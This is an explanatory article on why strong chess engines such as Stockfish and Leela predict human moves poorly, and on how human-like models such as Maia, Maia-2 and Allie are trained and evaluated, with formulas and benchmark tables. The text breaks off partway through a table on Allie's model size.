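# Chess programs that play like people: why the strongest engines are poor models of human play, and how human-like ones are built and tested

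## Chess engines, ratings and what people want from a chess program

A chess engine is a computer program that looks for the strongest move in a chess position. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2005 engines were definitively stronger than the best human players, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020). People kept playing chess, and in 2019 they played more than a billion games online.

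The human-move model is a second kind of chess program, developed alongside engines. It is a neural network (a large set of numbers that training adjusts on examples) built to predict the move that a person of a given rating would play, including bad moves. The same four researchers introduced one called Maia, and Allie is a later one. An engine and a human-move model can share almost all their code and still choose different moves in most positions, because the best move is often not the one a person is most likely to play.

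### How Stockfish picks a move

Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, has two main parts. An evaluation function gives each position a score, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. A search looks ahead by trying a move, the replies to it and the answers to those replies. It evaluates the positions where the lines stop, then works backwards, assuming each side always picks its best move. Programmers call this minimax and count its depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The number of positions grows very fast with depth, since White has 20 legal moves at the start and both sides usually have more later. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, a complete search would reach only depth 8 or perhaps 10, even at millions of positions a second.

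Alpha-beta pruning saves much of that work without losing accuracy. Suppose the search has found that one move keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a knight. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because the opponent could always choose the one that wins the knight. Stockfish also discards or shortens lines that look unpromising, which risks errors, and follows forcing lines, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply on average, so it sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

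For years experts wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand, as a weighted sum of terms for things such as pieces, king safety and pawn structure. In August 2020 Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small, fast neural network as an alternative, and version 16.1 dropped the handwritten rules altogether. This matters for reading older research, because the Stockfish that McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested in 2020 still had those rules. The newest release, Stockfish 19 of September 2026, relies on one network. Its developers trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions, which they rescored using a strong network from the rival engine Leela.

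### How AlphaZero and Leela pick a move

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the handmade evaluation with a deep neural network that produces two things for any position *s*:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

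Here **p** is the policy, a probability for each legal move, and *v* is the value, a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). θ stands for the numbers inside the network. The search, Monte Carlo tree search, runs many simulated lines from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, and have not yet been tried often. It then chooses a move based on how often the simulations visited each one.

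Training starts from random numbers. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing every move by search, and afterwards adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the gap between the forecast *v* and the actual result *z*. The second penalises a policy that differs from **π**, the search's distribution over the moves. The third only keeps the network's weights small. So the policy gradually learns, without any human games, to predict at once what the search took many simulations to work out, and a better policy then improves the next search.

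AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for the version of Stockfish it played, and won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, though some critics later contested the conditions. The two designs still differ widely in search speed. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) gives 40 thousand positions a second for Leela, which follows AlphaZero's design, and about 50 million for Stockfish with its first neural network. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can exceed 500 million on the best hardware.

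Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like" because it examines relatively few lines, and many commentators described its style of play in similar terms. But a program can search selectively without choosing the moves that people choose. When researchers tested engines of both designs, they predicted human moves poorly.

### Ratings, and how far ahead the engines are

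Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating system, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. A rating means something only through differences. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player 200 points above an opponent gets 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>), or about 0.76: 76 points from 100 games, in whatever mixture of wins and draws. After each game a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual score and the expected one.

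Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 rating list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are tied for second with 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*. *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* (Jacobs, March 2026) put modern Stockfish at about 3653. If these ratings are taken at face value, Stockfish is 849 points ahead of Carlsen, and the Elo formula predicts that he would score about three quarters of a point in 100 games against it, equivalent to one or two draws.

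Engine ratings should be read with some caution, because a rating holds only within the pool of players who earned it, and engines mostly play engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4093 on a list for Fischer Random Chess, which shuffles the starting position, and at 3829 on a list for another variant. Stockfish's developers consider a rating on the human scale almost impossible to establish, because a person would have to keep playing the program until they had at least a handful of wins and draws. In the 2020 release notes for Stockfish 11, they estimated that the program, on an ordinary four-core processor, would match the human champion even if he had a thousand times as much thinking time as it did, and later versions are stronger.

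Much of the research on human play draws on Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its games. Lichess rates players with Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A newcomer starts at 1500, give or take 1000. In 2020 the mean rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000, so a "1500 player" in a Lichess study is a fairly typical user of the site. Lichess warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* against comparing its ratings with FIDE's.

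### Centipawns, winning chances and blunders

Engines traditionally express evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is how far it falls short of the engine's best move, and the average over a game is a crude measure of how well someone played. It is crude because a loss of 300 centipawns, which is disastrous in a level game, changes little for a player who is already far ahead.

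Researchers and websites therefore convert centipawns into a chance of winning. Lichess fitted its conversion to games among players rated 2300:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,\times\,\text{centipawns}}} - 1\right)$$

On this curve, an advantage of 100 centipawns corresponds to about 59%. A fall from 0 to −300 lowers the percentage by about 25 points, while a fall from +900 to +600 lowers it by only about six.

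No single conversion from an engine's evaluation to a chance of winning holds for every player. Stockfish now scales its evaluation so that a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of an outright win against an equally strong copy of itself, but its developers point out that the true chance depends on the opponent and the time available. McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead built a lookup table by rounding evaluations to the nearest ten centipawns and counting how often players with each evaluation went on to win.

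They then defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. On the Lichess curve, which differs slightly from their table, a player in a level position blunders by losing about 110 centipawns, or roughly a pawn. The drop from +900 to +600 would not count as a blunder.

All these measures start from an engine's evaluation of the position, which includes no information about the player. Lichess acknowledges that Stockfish can assess whether a move is sound but not how hard it was to find.

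### The clock

Online games are mostly fast. A label such as "5+3" means each player starts with five minutes and gains three seconds, the increment, after every move. Lichess sorts games by estimated duration, which is the starting time in seconds plus 40 times the increment, so a 5+3 game is estimated at 420 seconds, or seven minutes. Games estimated at under three minutes are bullet (UltraBullet if under 30 seconds), those from three minutes to just under eight are blitz, those from eight to just under 25 are rapid, and anything longer is classical. The boundaries have shifted a little; in the 2020 paper, rapid ends at 15 minutes.

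Each format has its own rating, and a player can be noticeably better at one than another. McIlroy-Young and colleagues excluded bullet games from their data, reasoning that players at that speed often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. They also excluded moves made with under 30 seconds left. Their results therefore describe people who had at least a little time to think, but much less than in a slow tournament game.

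### Opponent, teacher, partner, analyst

People want at least four different things from a chess program, and a program that is excellent for one can be bad for another.

An engine used as an analyst shows which move was best and how much worse the alternatives were. The strongest engines do this very well, and greater strength makes them better at it. Professionals routinely prepare with engines. Even researchers who build models of human moves rely on Stockfish's evaluations to label a human move a blunder. The dispute is about the other three uses.

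As engines improved, playing against them became less fun and less instructive, so chess sites weakened them, usually by limiting how many plies the search may look ahead. Lichess offers eight such levels. A streamer called ZugAddict once spent about three hours trying to beat the top one in a one-minute game, and Lichess gave him a unique trophy when he succeeded. The lower levels are easier to beat, but players had long suspected that a weakened engine does not lose the way a weaker person does, and somebody who practises against it may be preparing for mistakes that no human opponent will make.

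A teacher needs some idea of what the pupil is likely to see and to miss. The engine's top move may work only because of a resource eight plies later that the pupil would never find. Vidit Gujrathi, an Indian grandmaster, makes a related complaint about broadcasts in Hindustan Times' *Why Vidit Gujrathi chose AI as his next move* (July 2026). He argues that engines do not convey what a grandmaster is thinking, so viewers look at the screen and wonder why the player isn't making such an easy move. Gujrathi built a model, Kibitz, to predict what grandmasters will play. Its first choice matched the move played 56% of the time on a set of past games that he calls fairly small.

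A partner is on your side of the board and has to leave you positions you can handle. Jacobs observes that engines assume perfect play from both sides. If you have to find the next move yourself, a line that wins only with perfect play may be worth less to you than a modest, solid one.

There is a reasonable case for using the engine even in these three roles. A pupil presumably wants to learn good moves, and a model that imitates club players will pass on their bad habits. A stronger teammate ought to win more games. Experiments can settle whether the engine does work better, and the answer may differ between roles.

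### The 2020 question

Computer chess researchers had mostly asked which move a player should make. McIlroy-Young and colleagues asked, "What move will a human at this skill level play?" They also asked whether one can predict that a person is about to blunder.

The wording excludes a program that is merely tuned to score 50% against players rated 1500. Such a program could be said to play at their level, but it would not necessarily make the same moves. It might play perfectly for thirty moves and then give away its queen, while the humans get into trouble through a series of small mistakes. The researchers therefore wanted the program to match human decisions move by move at each skill level, and treated the overall score as a separate matter.

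The researchers had three reasons for studying this in chess. Superhuman programs already exist, so a lack of playing strength does not limit which human levels a machine could imitate. Sites such as Lichess record the position, the move and the time the player took for each decision. And players range from complete beginners to the world champion, with ratings that reliably measure their skill. Few other activities offer all three. The researchers were also thinking of fields such as medicine and law, where people might one day work with systems that outperform them. It is hard even to define agreement with human decisions precisely in those fields, but in chess one can count how often a program predicts the move the player made.

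## Measuring how far a strong engine is from human play

Researchers first counted matches between people's moves and an engine's to catch cheats. The 2006 world championship match between Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik led to an unproven accusation that Kramnik was getting moves from a computer. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, tried to reproduce the evidence. In *Chess Research and Public Interests*, Regan (2026) says he started from the principle that the wider the gap in value between the best move and any other, the more likely a strong player is to find the best move. A high number of matches may therefore mean only that the positions were easy.

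Regan's later system, which FIDE uses, allows for this. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), it estimates the probability *r*<sub>i</sub> that an honest player of a given skill picks the engine's first choice in position *i*, then compares the expected total with the actual one:

$$z = \frac{M - E}{\sigma}$$

Here *M* is the number of matches the player made and *E* is the expected number, the sum of all the *r*<sub>i</sub>. The standard deviation σ is how far the count typically varies by chance, and its square is the sum of *r*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>i</sub>) over the positions. A *z* of about 4 is grounds for suspicion. A player who faces 200 positions with *r*<sub>i</sub> = 0.5 should match about 100 times, and would need about 128 matches to reach a *z* of 4. The method works only because honest players often choose different moves from the engine.

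In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues treated the human move as the correct answer and scored each engine by how often it chose that move.

### The test and its filters

The researchers took Lichess games from December 2019, a month they had kept out of all training. They used only games in which both players' ratings fell in the same 100-point bin. There were nine bins, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. They drew 10,000 games for each bin, then dropped the first 10 plies of every game and any move by a player with under 30 seconds left, which left roughly 500,000 positions per bin. Each program chose one move in each position, and its accuracy was the share of its moves that matched the person's. Plotting its accuracy for each bin gives a curve across ratings.

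A good imitator of 1500-rated players should have a high curve that peaks near 1500 and falls on both sides, because players at other levels choose different moves. The bins are large enough to show this peak. Even if each game counted as a single observation, the sampling error would be about one percentage point either way, and the real error is smaller.

Each filter makes the task cleaner but excludes some real games. The range of bins leaves out beginners and experts. The pairing rule leaves out games between players of very different strength, in which people play differently. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 726,120 positions from tournament games and found that players facing a higher-rated opponent made notably larger errors when they were ahead.

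The opening filter removes moves that many players know by heart, which engines also match easily. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* found a strong association between human and engine opening books, with 44% to 80% of choices overlapping, depending on the position. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) ran a recent Leela network on 31,169 opening positions, where it matched 50% of human moves, compared with 39% to 43% on more general sets of Lichess positions. Dropping the opening therefore probably lowers every program's score. The middlegame is harder to predict. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained models on the text of games and found that they were least accurate around ply 50.

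Moves made in a hurry turn out not to be random, although the 30-second rule was meant to remove random moves made in a panic. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* that a network with no information about the clock still matched 57% of the moves people made with under 5% of their time left.

Dziwniel and Lu also measured how much the filters raise a model's score. They tested Maia-3, the 2026 successor to Maia, on games from May 2026. It matched 57.5% of moves under its own filters, which keep only blitz games and drop the first 10 plies and everything after a clock falls below 30 seconds. It matched 57.0% on all blitz positions, and 55.5% when bullet and rapid were added. So the filters change the score only slightly, although they discard about 29% of blitz positions. The standard test still leaves out the time scramble, which matters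 to someone who wants a blitz opponent.

### What Stockfish and Leela scored

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth from 1 to 15, and eight versions of Leela from different points in its training. Limiting search depth and using a less-trained version are both natural ways to weaken an engine. The table gives the rating bin whose moves each of ten versions predicted best. Leela's ratings come from the project's internal scale and are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

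| Program | Best-predicted bin | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 1900 | 39.8% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 1900 | 40.6% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |

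Across all rating bins, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every search depth matched the strongest players best, including depth 1, which is by far the weakest version. If reducing the depth made Stockfish play like a weaker person, the shallow versions would have matched the lower-rated players best.

The strongest versions of Stockfish also best predicted the moves of nearly all players. Even for an 1100-rated player, the most accurate version was one that plays far better than that player. Depths 11, 13 and 15 were almost equally accurate, despite clear differences in strength. Search depth affects how often Stockfish wins, but the changes it makes to Stockfish's play have little to do with how people improve.

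Each version of Leela predicted human moves with nearly the same accuracy at every player rating. Version 2700, for example, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The early versions predicted weak players slightly better than strong ones, as a model of weak play should, but the finished program predicted weak players better than the early versions did.

The experiment covered only these two methods of weakening, so it leaves open whether some other method would do better.

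Newer engines have not closed the gap. Siu and Istead tested a current Leela network, BT4, on 11.3 million positions from the Maia benchmark, and it matched 43.1% of human moves. It matched 41.3% on a separate blitz set and 40.8% on a rapid set. On 25,000 positions from a collection of mostly over-the-board games, with the openings included, it matched 47.7%. The drop from 46% in the 2020 test to 43% means little, because the positions differ and BT4 chose its moves without search. But Leela has become much stronger since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new network design alone added more than 100 Elo points.

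Stronger players agree with engines more often. The statistical model that Regan and colleagues used projects that a player rated 2500 would choose an engine's top move in roughly 48% to 55% of positions, depending on the set of games. The mismatch therefore matters most for club players looking for an opponent or a teacher, and somewhat less for grandmasters.

### Why the moves differ

The best-supported cause of the gap is the training goal. Leela learned to predict the moves its own search preferred, while Maia, a similar kind of network, learned to predict people's moves. Siu and Istead tested both networks without search on the same 11.3 million positions and found that Leela's matched the human move 43.1% of the time and Maia 51.2%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the networks also differ in design, but Leela's is newer and more advanced.

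Search is a second cause. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this directly by letting Maia run 10 simulations of tree search before choosing a move, and its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. More simulations made no further difference. The drop is probably because search finds a refutation the player never saw and steers the program away from the natural-looking move. This is the right behavior for analysis, but a program imitating that player should still choose the natural-looking move.

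Search explains only part of the gap. Stockfish matched people better at depth 15 than at depth 5, and Leela without search still matches only about 43% of moves. Monroe and colleagues also note that Jacob and colleagues adapted tree search in 2022 so that it slightly improved move-matching. Search probably makes the match worse when it overrules a good model of human habits.

Engines also choose moves for their result against the best replies, though how much of the mismatch this explains has to be inferred. There is some evidence that it contributes. Haworth, Biswas and Regan (2015), in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, observe that a person is more likely to choose a move that ranks first early in an engine's search and stays there than one that emerges only at the last depth. The flaw in an attractive move may become visible only after many plies. Conversely, *Engine-Equal,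 Human-Unequal* (2026) documents a reproducible skew in the results of positions that engines assess as equal.

The last proposed cause is that a weakened engine makes mistakes in different positions from a person. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied where people go wrong in positions with at most six pieces (*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, 2016). Computers have solved these positions, and a tablebase lists the result of each one with perfect play. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They had 24.6 million decisions in such positions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 from international tournaments.

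They defined a position's blunder potential, β, as the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player were *c* times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, the blunder rate would be

$$\gamma_c = \frac{\beta}{c - (c - 1)\beta}$$

This fits the data well with *c* at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. Where half the moves are blunders, it gives blunder rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players. The danger in the position mattered more than the player's skill. In the online games, raising β by 0.2 increased the blunder rate by more than the difference between the rates of players rated 1200 and 1800. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

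Human mistakes thus depend closely on the position. A depth-limited engine should instead fail when the punishment lies just beyond the last ply it searches. This is a reasonable inference from how the engine works, and the Stockfish curves fit it, but the 2020 paper did not compare Stockfish's mistakes with people's one by one. Its breakdown by the quality of the human move covers only Maia and Leela. Nearly every version of Maia predicted human blunders better than every version of Leela.

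Two other studies suggest that matching an engine's strength to people's is not enough to make it play like them. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared people with an engine of similar strength, move by move, and found that people who departed from the engine's choice sometimes got better results.

Regan and colleagues compared strong players with full-strength engines. People's average error grew steeply as the game became more lopsided, while the engines' error stayed nearly flat when they were ahead. People made large mistakes on about 4% of moves, and engines hardly ever did. People also steered towards forcing play, where there are few reasonable moves, even when engines advised them. There is no obvious way to reproduce these habits by adjusting only an engine's search depth.

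### Why no program can score 100%

Different people play different moves in the same position, and one person may not choose the same move twice. A program that names a single move can do no better than name the most popular one. If *h*<sub>i</sub>(*m*) is the share of players at some level who would play move *m* in position *i*, the highest possible accuracy over *N* positions is

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_m h_i(m)$$

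*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) considers a position in which five moves are about equally good and the rest are much worse. Each of the five should have a probability near 20%, so even a perfect model of the players would predict the wrong move about four times in five.

Their full model, which they fitted to tournament games by players rated from 1600 to 2700, turns engine evaluations into probabilities:

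$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Here δ<sub>i</sub> is how much worse move *i* is than the best move, measured in pawns and scaled for lopsided positions, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of the best move. The numbers *s* and *c* describe the player; this *c* is unrelated to the one in the blunder formula. For a rating of 2500, Regan and colleagues later used *s* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.50. If there are only two sensible moves, a tenth of a pawn apart, the model predicts that a 2500-rated player will choose the better one about 67% of the time, so nobody could predict the player's move in that position more accurately than that.

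Nobody knows the maximum share of human moves a model could predict in ordinary games, because most positions occur only once. Dziwniel and Lu's model matched 57.9% of moves under Maia-3's filters, slightly more than Maia-3 did. Monroe and colleagues point out that even a network trained to predict Leela's choices cannot get near 100% accuracy, since Leela's self-play involves chance and many positions have several best moves.

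Low agreement with human moves is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that an engine plays unlike people. In the 2020 test, Stockfish at depth 15 and the strongest version of Leela chose the same move in only 47% of positions. That version of Leela agreed 63% of the time with the Maia trained on 1900-rated players, but at most 46% of the time with the players themselves. Some of its apparent distance from people comes from the variety among people. The stronger evidence that engines imitate people poorly is that their agreement with players does not peak at the right ratings and that Maia predicts the same players better.

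### Looking past the first choice

Top-1 accuracy, the measure used in all these comparisons, is based only on the model's most likely move. Haworth and colleagues list several weaknesses of move matching as a test of a player's skill. Forced moves change the score without revealing anything about skill, equally good alternatives count as misses, and the method uses less information than any other they reviewed. Accepting any move of equal value would fix the second problem, but it would not test whether a human-like program can predict which of two good moves a person prefers.

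A simple additional measure is the average probability the model gave to the move the person played, which Siu and Istead call expected accuracy. On the 11.3 million positions, it was 0.32 for the Leela network and between 0.39 and 0.45 for three human-move models. Another measure is the logarithmic penalty, −ln *q*, where *q* is that probability. The penalty grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, so a model scores very badly when it gives almost no probability to a move that a person played.

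Neither measures how bad the model's other moves are. Dziwniel and Lu therefore sampled moves from the model's policy, measured their average centipawn loss with Stockfish, and compared it with people's average loss in the same positions. This is closer to what an opponent would experience, because a program that always plays its most likely move leaves out the less common mistakes.

In an invented position, models A and B both favour the most popular move, but B also gives a 5% chance to a move that loses the queen for nothing and that no player at this level would choose.

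| Move | Human players | Centipawn loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular move | 60% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Second choice | 30% | 20 | 30% | 25% |
| Third choice | 10% | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| Giving away the queen | 0% | 900 | 0% | 5% |

Models A and B both have a top-1 accuracy of 60%. A gives the human move an average probability of 0.46 and B gives it 0.445, and their logarithmic penalties are 0.90 and 0.95, so B scores only slightly worse on these measures. But A's sampled moves lose 12 centipawns on average, the same as the people's, while B's lose 56. If B faced a similar choice on each of 40 moves, it would give away its queen at least once in 87% of games, so people would soon notice that it doesn't play like a person.

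Centipawn loss also has faults. Anderson and colleagues warn that an engine may rate one move above another even though both lead to the same result, so a small loss need not be an error. An average can also hide odd play. A third program that chose the popular move 98.7% of the time and gave away its queen the other 1.3% would again have a top-1 accuracy of 60% and an average loss of 12 centipawns. Its average probability for the human move would be 0.59, well above model A's 0.46, because that measure rewards overconfidence. The logarithmic penalty would reveal the problem, since the program gives no probability to the moves that 40% of players choose, and so would a count of lost queens.

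## Training a network to predict human moves

AlphaZero trains its network to match the results of its own search. To build Maia, McIlroy-Young and colleagues kept the form of that network, including its policy and value outputs, but trained it to predict the moves people had played on Lichess. Three later systems, Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3, each changed part of this method and raised the share of human moves that a network can predict. That share matters most for programs that serve as opponents and for teachers who need to anticipate a pupil's mistakes.

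### Maia: nine networks for nine levels

The researchers trained a separate network for each 100-point rating bin from 1100 to 1900. Each one learned from 12 million games, played from 2017 to 2019, in which both players belonged to its bin. That many games are enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman play. The researchers applied the same time filters as in their tests. They kept each position with probability 1/32, presumably so that long runs of nearly identical positions would not dominate the training. Each network trained for 400,000 steps on 1,024 positions at a time, or about 410 million positions in all.

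The networks are small for chess engines. Each has six blocks of two convolutional layers, which compute new features for every square from that square and the ones around it. A version with four times as many blocks and five times as many features per square predicted moves only slightly better and took far more computation to run.

For each position, training reduces this quantity:

$$l = -\ln p(m) + (z - v)^2$$

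Here *m* is the move the person played, *p*(*m*) is the probability the policy gave it, and *z* and *v* are again the actual and forecast results. This is AlphaZero's formula without the term that keeps the weights small, and with the human move in place of the search's distribution over moves. The first part, the cross-entropy, is the logarithmic penalty from the previous section.

Training with cross-entropy pulls the network's move probabilities towards the frequencies with which people play each move, bad moves included, even though a game record contains only one move for each position. Suppose 60% of players in a certain kind of position choose one move and 40% choose another. If the network gives the popular move probability *p* and the other move 1 − *p*, its average penalty is −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*). This is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is 0.6, and rises to 0.98 when *p* is 0.9.

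Maia predicts the legal move to which its network gives the highest probability. It does not search, because search lowers its accuracy. The table shows where five of the nine networks scored highest.

| Network | Best-predicted bin | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

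Each Maia network is most accurate for players rated at or slightly above the level it was trained on, and its accuracy declines steadily for players rated higher or lower. Neither Stockfish nor Leela showed this pattern at any strength. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and this equalled the best accuracy of either engine at any level.

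Maia's networks for different rating levels differ only modestly. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, and the 1100 and 1300 networks in 79%. Much of what Maia learned is common to club players, and choosing the right network for a player's rating improves accuracy by only a few percentage points.

### Predicting blunders

All the programs predict people's good moves more accurately than bad ones, since a good move is often obvious and there are many ways to go wrong. But Maia is more accurate than Leela even on blunders. This matters for an opponent, because a program that matched only the good moves would not make human mistakes.

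McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network for a simpler task, predicting whether a player will blunder on the next move. Half the test positions were followed by a blunder, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone, and 71.7% when it also had the players' ratings, the remaining time and Stockfish's evaluation. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 56.4% and 63.0% with the same inputs. The specialised network also did far better than Maia's move predictions did when used for this task.

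A teacher could use such a network to warn a pupil, but the balanced test makes it look more reliable than it would be in a game. If one move in twenty were a blunder and the network were equally accurate on blunders and other moves, only about 12% of its warnings would come before a blunder.

Blunders are easier to predict in positions that many people have faced. For positions that occurred more than ten times, the best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. Almost all of these positions come from the opening or the late endgame, where exact positions recur.

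### One network for all levels

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions can change erratically from one level to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a checkmate in one move, from a puzzle rated 1500, that the 1100 network found but the 1700 network missed. Such inconsistency makes the networks a poor guide for a teacher who wants to know what a pupil will learn to see next.

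With the nine networks, the probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating in about 1% of positions. With Maia-2, a single network that receives both players' ratings, it did so in 27%. In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the winning move rose steadily from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and that move became its most probable one at 1500.

A perfect model would not score 100% on this measure, because one tiny dip disqualifies a position, and Anderson and colleagues found that stronger players blunder more often in some positions. Tang and colleagues deliberately allowed Maia-2 to predict such reversals.

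Maia-2 combines the ratings with the position by means of attention, an operation that mixes information between parts of the input, called tokens. Each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value (not to be confused with the value of a position). The better one token's query fits another's key, the more of the other's value flows into it. In Maia-2 the tokens are eight maps of board features that convolutional layers have computed. Each of 11 rating bands has an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts, and the network adds the players' embeddings to the queries:

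$$Q^* = Q + (\mathbf{e}_a \oplus \mathbf{e}_o)W^*$$

Here **e**<sub>a</sub> is the list for the player to move and **e**<sub>o</sub> is the list for the opponent, ⊕ joins the two lists end to end, and *W*\* is a table of learned weights. The ratings thus change which features of the position influence the predicted move, while almost all the weights are the same for every level. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6%.

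Maia-2 learned from 169 million rapid games, with extra weight on games between players of different strength, which Maia had excluded. An additional output predicted facts about the move, such as which piece moved and whether it gave check.

Tang and colleagues report an average gain of almost two percentage points over the earlier system, but this compares Maia-2 with the 1500 network alone. The gain is smaller against whichever of the three Maia networks they tested does best for each group of players:

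| Players' ratings | Best of the three Maia networks | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5% (Maia 1100) | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 52.6% (Maia 1500) | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 53.2% (Maia 1900) | 53.9% |

The average gain is then about 0.8 points. Other tests that used the Maia network closest to each player's rating found different gains. Siu and Istead found 1.8 points on the 11.3 million positions of the Maia benchmark, while Monroe and colleagues' figures for a set of blitz games differ by only 0.4 points. Consistency between levels improves more clearly than accuracy does.

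The skill-aware attention contributes to the accuracy. A version of Maia-2 trained only on Maia's source games averaged 52.7% accuracy. When Tang and colleagues removed the attention layers and attached the ratings to the board features instead, accuracy fell to 51.8%. Removing only the extra output lowered it to 52.1%.

### Allie: a game as a sequence of moves

Language models predict the next word from the words before it. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, applied the same method to chess. Their model, Allie, has a vocabulary of 1,968 possible moves, each named by its starting and destination squares, so "e2e4" is one token. A game begins with tokens for the players' ratings and the time control, followed by the moves in order. The input never includes the board position, so Allie has to infer it from the moves.

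In human games, the network's first choice was legal essentially every time. In games of random legal moves, which look nothing like its training data, its first choice was legal 99.9% of the time, falling to 96.6% when the king was in check.

Allie is a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, with 355 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. It started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text. The training set came from all the blitz games played on Lichess in 2022, thinned out so that each 100-point rating band had roughly the same number. That left 91 million games, which the model went through about 40 times. It learned to predict the next move, the game's result, and how long the player would think.

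Because the result comes from a game between people, the value estimates who would win between people, which can differ from an engine's evaluation. In one opening position, Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning, but Allie gave White 79%, since Black needed a series of precise moves to keep the advantage. Black made a mistake and lost within five moves. The researchers selected this single example, but Allie was also more accurate on average. In decisive games between players within 10 rating points of each other, Allie predicted the winner from middlegame positions 65.6% of the time and Stockfish 62.9%.

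On 884,049 positions from blitz games kept out of its training data, Allie's policy matched 55.7% of human moves. The Maia network closest to each player's rating matched 51.6%. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7% when given the games as text.

Some of Allie's lead over Maia may come from the test itself. Allie trained on blitz games from the same year as the test games, while Maia's training ended in 2019 and mixed several time controls. Allie is also much larger. Zhang and colleagues checked what size and data contribute by training other versions:

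| Change to Allie | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half the training games | −1.0 points |
| 124 million parameters | −1.2 points |
| 774 million parameters | +0.3 points |

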